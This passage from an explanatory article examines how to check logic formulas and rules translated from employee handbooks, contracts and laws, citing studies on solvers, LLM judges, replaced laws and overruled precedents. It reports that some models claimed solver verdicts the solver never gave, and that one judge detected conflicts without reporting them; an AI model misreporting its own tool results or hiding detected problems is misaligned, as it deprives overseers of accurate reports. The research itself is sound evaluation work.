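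An organisation could apply the same idea to the rules themselves. Three models would translate each section of its handbook into logic, and a solver would compare the results. If one model wrote `(>= tenureMonths 12)` and the others wrote `(> tenureMonths 12)`, the solver would return the example of an employee with exactly 12 months' service, and someone could look up the answer. The models would need a shared list of variables. They would also need all the relevant text, because three models given only section 4 would probably all omit the exception for fixed-term staff, and the solver would find no difference between their translations.

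### Readings from a grammar

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) obtain the second formula without a language model. Their program analyses the source sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of hand-written rules about English. An ambiguous sentence can have several analyses. For example, "Every student read a book" might mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book or other. The program converts each analysis into a formula, and a solver checks whether any of these is equivalent to the formula under test. If one is, the program certifies the formula under test. It rejects that formula only if it has searched all the analyses it can handle and found no match. Otherwise, it abstains.

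Clark and Katz compared their program with versions of the other checks on the same formulas. Some formulas were correct, and others had one deliberate error, such as a reversed arrow or an extra "not". The table gives results for ProofWriter, a set of short, simple sentences, and LongFaithCheck, a new set of longer ones. Every check except FOL-Proof used the model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Check | ProofWriter: correct accepted | ProofWriter: wrong rejected | LongFaithCheck: correct accepted | LongFaithCheck: wrong rejected |
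|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model judges the formula directly | 80% | 98% | 99% | 50% |
| Round trip with solver | 90% | 22% | 5% | 96% |
| Entailment in both directions | 40% | 81% | 38% | 72% |
| Round trip and two-way entailment | 37% | 85% | 4% | 99% |

On short sentences, the round trip accepted nearly four in five wrong formulas, as expected of a test that doesn't use the source sentence. Qwen could describe a wrong formula accurately and then reproduce it. On long sentences, it could seldom reproduce any formula, so the check rejected almost everything. Larger models would make fewer translation mistakes and reject fewer correct formulas, but the round trip would still miss any error that all the steps preserve. Two-way entailment, which uses the source sentence, caught more of the errors on short sentences but rejected most correct formulas.

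FOL-Proof's perfect scores come from very restricted English. The ProofWriter test used only translations already certified as correct. On the full set of reference translations, the program accepted 77.8% and abstained on the rest. Its default version does not handle words such as "must" and "may", most relative clauses, or full statements about time, and its logic has no arithmetic. The program would therefore probably abstain on section 4, which has a relative clause ("who have worked here") and a 12-month threshold.

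The program also accepts any reading the grammar allows. On another dataset, PrOntoQA, this caused 42 disagreements with the reference answers, all on sentences of the form "As are not B". People normally take this to mean that no A is B, but the grammar also allows the reading that not every A is B, and the program certified formulas with that weaker meaning. Section 19 has the same form: "Staff on fixed-term contracts are not eligible for parental leave." A formula that requires only that at least one fixed-term employee be ineligible could pass.

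Finally, someone has to decide how the grammar's analyses correspond to an organisation's own predicates. Clark and Katz used a language model to help write these conversion rules for each dataset, then tested the rules and froze them. A mistake in a rule would affect every sentence that used it, and the solver would not detect the mistake. For policies, the method seems most useful for short definitions and simple prohibitions, provided a person sees which reading the program matched.

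### Solver verdicts on contracts

A solver can also decide entailment itself if a language model turns both the premise and the hypothesis into formulas. The solver returns "entailed" if the premise and the negation of the hypothesis cannot both be true, and "contradicted" if the premise and the hypothesis cannot both be true. Otherwise, it returns "not mentioned". In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) compared this method with direct judgement on examples from ContractNLI, the dataset of non-disclosure agreements.

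They first relabelled the examples according to strict logic, and 71 changed from "entailed" to "not mentioned". In one, the contract limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the hypothesis forbids use for purposes not stated in the agreement. The hypothesis follows only if the agreement states why the information was disclosed, though a lawyer might well accept it anyway. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the new labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a hypothesis was entailed or not mentioned.

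Wang and colleagues then tested five models in three ways. A model could judge the English text directly, write formulas and judge those, or write formulas for the solver Z3 to judge. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%.

| Model | Judges the text | Judges its own formulas | Solver judges the formulas | Formulas unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
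| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The solver did better than direct judgement only when Claude wrote the formulas. The other models often wrote code that still did not work after three rounds of correction, and these cases counted as errors.

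For a policy check, the kind of error matters more than the overall score. Claude wrongly accepted unsupported hypotheses in 20.3% of all cases when it judged the text directly, compared with 3.9% with the solver. However, supported hypotheses marked as "not mentioned" rose from 2.5% to 5.4%. With the solver, the other models also made fewer false acceptances but many more false rejections. The strict labels favour a solver, though, and a court might accept the more generous reading.

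The solver doesn't check whether the formulas match the text, so it can validly derive a conclusion from an assumption that the model invented. The researchers prompted the model to write out the assumptions behind each contract as formulas. In a case about returning materials on request, the model added permissions and continuing duties that the contract didn't contain. Using this method on a policy also means translating the handbook into logic a second time, which is the step that the check is supposed to test.

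A separate program should run the solver and record its output, because a model's claim to have used a solver is not evidence that it did. When Wang and colleagues prompted the models to judge formulas the models had written by running the solver on them, the models' output often contained verdicts that the solver did not give for those formulas. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding unusable formulas lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

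The researchers propose using the solver to find missing assumptions. When the verdict is "not mentioned", the solver would look for the smallest set of added statements that would change it, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. In the example about the purpose of disclosure, the lawyer would only have to confirm that the agreement states that purpose. A policy's owner could answer such questions without reading formulas.

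## When the document supports a rule that is not true

A formal rule can misstate what employees are entitled to or have to do even when the rendered sentence matches it exactly and the judge correctly returns "entailed". The entailment check does not test whether the source document is correct, and the document can be faulty in several ways.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The document contains a mistake. | The board agreed to grant parental leave after 6 months, but someone typed 12 in the handbook. |
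| A newer version has replaced it. | The rules come from the 2024 handbook, and the 2026 edition has a different service requirement. |
| A higher authority overrides it. | Section 19 denies leave to fixed-term staff, but a new law grants it to all employees. |
| Another document contradicts it. | The employer's benefits leaflet promises leave to full-time staff on fixed-term contracts. |
| Nobody follows it. | The handbook requires a signed paper form, but managers have accepted emails for years. |

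No judge can find these faults from the handbook alone. Instructing the judge to ignore employment law keeps general knowledge out of the verdict, but it also prevents the judge from reporting that the law has changed. Someone has to check separately whether the handbook is still valid.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, say that the source for a legal claim must exist, support the claim, apply to the case, be current and have the legal status that the writer gives it. In their example, someone who has lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. One court rule sets a 30-day limit for civil appeals, but another gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A checker given only the first rule would correctly find support for a 30-day limit, although that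 limit doesn't apply to this person.

If a language model wrote the text, even the existence of its sources needs checking. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) describes an AI-written research report that relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation", which the researchers' verification program could not match to any real law. A policy summary containing an invented law would support rules as well as an accurate summary would.

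### Replaced laws and policies

In Germany, a tenant can object to a notice of termination on grounds of hardship. The objection needed a handwritten signature until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since 1 January 2025. A formal rule based on the old version of the law would pass a check against that version but reject valid objections sent by email.

Sometimes an older version of a rule is the right one to apply. In March 2020, German law capped an auditor's liability for a negligent audit of an unlisted company at €1 million. The cap is now €1.5 million. A company that lost €1.2 million because of an audit opinion from March 2020 can recover only €1 million, since the law in force at the time governs the claim. A formal rule therefore needs a start date and, once something replaces it, an end date.

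Both examples come from *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), which tested language models on 312 questions whose answers depend on the version of the law. For 113 of these, the right answer came from a single provision that has since changed. Claude Opus 4.5 got the correct outcome on 35% of them from memory and 64% with web search. It got 79% to 81% when a program read the date in the question and removed every version of the law not in force then. Web search worked better for recent dates than for older ones, probably because search engines favour current texts.

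### When the record of replacements has gaps

A date filter works only if someone has recorded which document replaced which, and when. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what language-model judges do when that record is incomplete. They used RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards, because the publisher's index lists every replacement. From this index they drew 48 pairs of an older RFC and its replacement, such as RFC 2821 and RFC 5321, two specifications for sending email.

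Every question had the form "As of date D, which document specifies T?" and came with an answer for the judge to review. The researchers wrote four kinds of answer, and only the first kind is wrong.

- A fault cites the old RFC for a date after its replacement.
- A control cites the new RFC for the same date.
- A date control cites the old RFC for a date before the new one existed.
- A decoy comes from a different pair, in which the newer RFC amends the older one without replacing it. The answer cites the older RFC, which is still in force.

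A judge that flags every old document would catch all the faults but also flag the date controls. A judge that flags a document whenever a newer one covers the same subject would flag the decoys.

The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement, so the judge had to infer it. In some runs, the judge also received a line from an amendment record giving the cited RFC's status. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason.

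With a complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A program that looked up each RFC in the record would have caught all 48 without a language model. The researchers then deleted half the links from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced RFCs as "in force". They also presented the same damaged record in three other ways. The first changed the line to "no replacement recorded", the second presented the line as an unverified note from an automated tagger, and the third kept "in force" but warned that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. The table shows how many of the 24 affected faults each judge caught.

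| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | "In force" with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer faults with the damaged record than with no record, even though it could still read both texts. In 75 of the 77 misses under the "in force" line, the judge raised no objection of any kind. When the comparison was repeated with a second random deletion, which shared half its links with the first, the number of faults caught fell from 22 to 4 for Gemini, from 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5, from 19 to 12 for Claude and from 17 to none for Gemma.

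The wording "no replacement recorded" is true but helped very little. The unverified note and the warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges, although the change for Claude was not statistically significant. They also brought back false alarms. This table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | Unverified note | "In force" with warning |
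|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was right about every decoy, so a judge that relied on it made few of these mistakes. After the researchers cast doubt on the record, the results for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude returned to roughly what they had been with the texts alone. Shah and colleagues conclude that these judges switched from one source to the other instead of weighing both in each case.

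The silent misses may have occurred because the reply format gave the judges no way to report a conflict between the record and the texts. When the researchers added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, GPT-5.5 for two, Gemma for three and Claude for none. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts without reporting them, but there is little sign that the other judges had.

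The judges' success from the texts alone may not carry over to policies. A new RFC usually repeats much of the old one's abstract, and the judges seem to have treated that resemblance as evidence of replacement. Every decoy they flagged from the texts alone had a title nearly identical to the newer RFC's. When the title had changed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15 faults, Claude seven and Gemma two. A short remote-work policy that replaces a chapter of an old handbook may not resemble it at all. The study also covers only the replacement of whole documents, whereas employers often amend a single clause. With 24 faults per test, small differences between judges mean little.

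An organisation can avoid the problem by keeping the record away from the judge. A program looks up the document in the record, the judge compares the texts, and a person reviews anything either flags. By Shah and colleagues' figures, this would have caught 47 of the 48 faults with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. When the judges saw the damaged record's "in force" lines, they caught 25, 33, 33 and 23, in the same order. Keeping the record separate would also have raised false alarms on six to nine of the 48 decoys.

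### Overruled precedents

Court decisions, which are much longer texts, raise the same problem because a later court can overrule a precedent or reverse a decision on appeal. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court decisions that explicitly overruled earlier ones. There were 236 pairs of cases, and the median decision had about 17,600 words. When asked to name the overruled case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. The researchers also named the earlier case and asked whether the decision had overruled it. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 gave it only 75% of the time and answered "false" in 55 cases. Gemini was right 42% of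 the time and mostly answered "unknown" otherwise.

Both models scored 100% when the researchers reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which the dates alone rule out. The models therefore had no trouble with chronology, but they struggled to recognise the overruling in a long text. Older language made this harder. GPT-5 named the overruled case correctly for 82% of decisions since 1954 but for only six of the 17 from before 1882.

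Shorter extracts can help. In Gao (2025), *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*, the non-profit Free Law Project gave models only the six sentences before and after each mention of the earlier case, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than 90% of the overrulings. But in Demir and Canbaz (2026), *Validate Your Authority*, where models also saw only the relevant paragraphs, the model that was best at sorting later treatment into five broad categories recognised only 70% of the 30 invalidated precedents. Courts often invalidate a precedent indirectly, for example by noting that another court has already overruled it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

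A model may also accept a false document over its own correct knowledge. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for instance by repealing or correcting it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% when given both acts. The researchers then altered dates, scope and other details in the acts to point towards wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 14.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though the prompt allowed the model to disregard misleading text. This behaviour is not a fault in an entailment judge, which is supposed to follow its premise, but it means the judge cannot be relied on to detect a false premise.

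### What silence means

The invented handbook contains nothing about working from abroad. The verdict on "Staff may work from abroad" is therefore "not mentioned", and so is the verdict on "Staff may not work from abroad". With D as the document and R as the rule:

"D does not entail R" is different from "D entails not-R"

Some software treats anything it cannot prove as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. If a handbook has no rule on working from abroad, a system that denies by default will turn down a request to do so, which may be a sensible precaution. But if a chatbot then tells the employee that the handbook forbids working from abroad, the statement is false.

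What a policy leaves out is sometimes informative. If an expenses policy lists what staff can claim for, most readers will assume that an unlisted item is not payable, but if a dress code lists what staff must not wear, they will assume that anything else is acceptable. An organisation that relies on such assumptions should have the policy's owner confirm them section by section and write them down. Once the expenses policy contains the sentence "Only the items listed here are payable", a judge can correctly answer "contradicted" for an unlisted item.

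Silence is easiest to misread when the document covers the subject but not the point at issue. Taranukhin and Shwartz have a separate label for this case, "no address". The amendment record in the RFC study, for example, was about replacements, so the judges treated a missing entry as evidence that no replacement had happened.

Software should also record why it refused a request, because the reason affects what the employee should do next. An employee told "Section 19 excludes you" might dispute how section 19 applies, while one told "The handbook does not cover this, so the system refused automatically" should ask someone to decide.

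### When two documents conflict

Within one handbook, a careful reader treats section 19 as an exception to section 4, but that reading is not safe across separate documents. Suppose the benefits leaflet reads, "Full-time staff on fixed-term contracts qualify for parental leave after 12 months." Section 19 denies them the leave. Which text prevails depends on when each was issued and who had the authority to issue it, and that information may be missing from both. If the judge gets both texts and has to choose one label, the label will match one text and won't show that the other contradicts it.

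Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, propose asking two questions about each statement. Can the model verify it? Can the model refute it? The result is a pair, ⟨u, v⟩, in which u records the answer about verification and v the answer about refutation. Each is true, false or, if the model gives no usable answer, undefined. Their system draws on a language model's general knowledge, but the same questions work for a set of documents. With the handbook and the leaflet as sources, the four main results are:

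| Supported | Refuted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | A permanent, full-time employee with two years' service is eligible for parental leave. |
| no | yes | A part-time employee on a fixed-term contract is eligible for parental leave. |
| yes | yes | A full-time employee on a fixed-term contract with two years' service is eligible for parental leave. |
| no | no | Parental leave lasts 16 weeks. |

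The third result shows the policy's owner that the documents conflict, and the fourth shows that they don't address the rule. Checking the rule against each document separately also identifies which ones conflict.

In classical logic, the conflict would let a solver prove any rule. Allen and colleagues therefore use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction about fixed-term staff proves nothing about expenses. They show that when a language model supplies the basic facts, the logic is still guaranteed to derive all the conclusions that follow from those facts and no others. This guarantee requires the system to store the model's first verdict on each statement and reuse it. It covers only the reasoning, so if the first verdict is wrong, the system will repeat the error every time it uses that verdict.

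The pair of answers also needs an explanation. In one of their examples, the model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492. It had plenty of relevant information, but the answer depends on whether "discovered" takes account of indigenous peoples and Norse explorers. A "no" to both questions can therefore mean either that the source doesn't address the statement or that the statement has more than one meaning.

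### When one clause has two readings

Section 11 of the invented handbook reads, "Unused holiday expires at the end of the year." The employer's holiday year runs from April to March. If "the year" means the calendar year, staff lose unused holiday on 31 December and cannot take it in February. If it means the holiday year, they can take it until 31 March.

A judge could reasonably accept either rule. An "entailed" label for the March rule depends on the second reading, but it doesn't show that another reading was possible. In a separate call, the same judge might also accept the December rule. A solver would find the conflict if the set contained both rules, but a translator usually writes only one, and then nothing reveals the other reading.

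Real legal texts often allow more than one answer. In the dataset that Demir and Canbaz used, 46 of the 239 precedents had more than one acceptable label, even though the researchers had excluded cases marked as open to reasonable disagreement. They counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any acceptable label. This is a fair way to score a model, but software has to apply one rule.

An answer of "ambiguous" is more useful with a verdict for each reading, such as "entailed if the year ends in March, contradicted if it ends in December". A rule that every reading supports can then pass. For any other rule, the policy's owner should write the chosen reading into the handbook, for example by changing section 11 to "expires on 31 March". Otherwise the next judge or the staff may read the clause differently.

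### The case for checking only against the document

For compliance work, agreement with the document may be the right target. An auditor who asks whether the software applies the approved leave policy wants a rule that matches the policy, even if the policy is ungenerous or badly thought out. A translator who quietly improved the policy while formalizing it would be making a decision that belongs to the employer.

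An employer's policy also makes some of its own statements true. Section 4 gives staff an entitlement they might not otherwise have and, within the limits of the law, determines who qualifies for it, so a rule that matches section 4 is correct. This does not extend to statements about things the employer doesn't control. For example, printing "The law gives fixed-term staff no right to parental leave" in the handbook would not make that sentence true.

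Checking against accepted documents is common even where truth is the explicit aim. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, cites a study which found that American fact-checkers test a claim against a web of accepted sources rather than directly against the world. However, the entailment check often uses only one source, while fact-checkers use many.

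The defence therefore depends on whoever maintains the document. That person needs the authority to correct it, a record of which version applied when, and reports from managers whose practice differs from the text, and must reopen old approvals when the text changes. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specifies how to revise a published verdict when the evidence changes. For a handbook, a simple procedure is to store the edition and the chosen reading with each approved rule, then recheck every rule when a new edition appears. Rechecking only the rules that cite an altered clause would miss a new exception elsewhere, such as section 19.

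With those arrangements in place, an "entailed" verdict can justify a claim about the document, but claims about the law or the workplace need other evidence.

| Claim | Does the defence permit it? |
|---|---|
| This rule follows from the 2026 handbook, if "the year" means the holiday year. | Yes |
| The 2026 handbook makes this employee eligible for parental leave. | Yes, if the employee's details are correct |
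| The 2026 handbook is the current policy. | No. Someone has to check the record of editions. |
| The law gives this employee no right to parental leave. | No. A lawyer has to check the law. |
| Managers grant leave to everyone who is eligible. | No. Someone has to look at actual decisions. |

A chatbot that applies the rules should name the source document in its answers. The check can support the claim "Under the 2026 handbook, you are eligible for parental leave," and the employee knows which document to question if the answer seems wrong.
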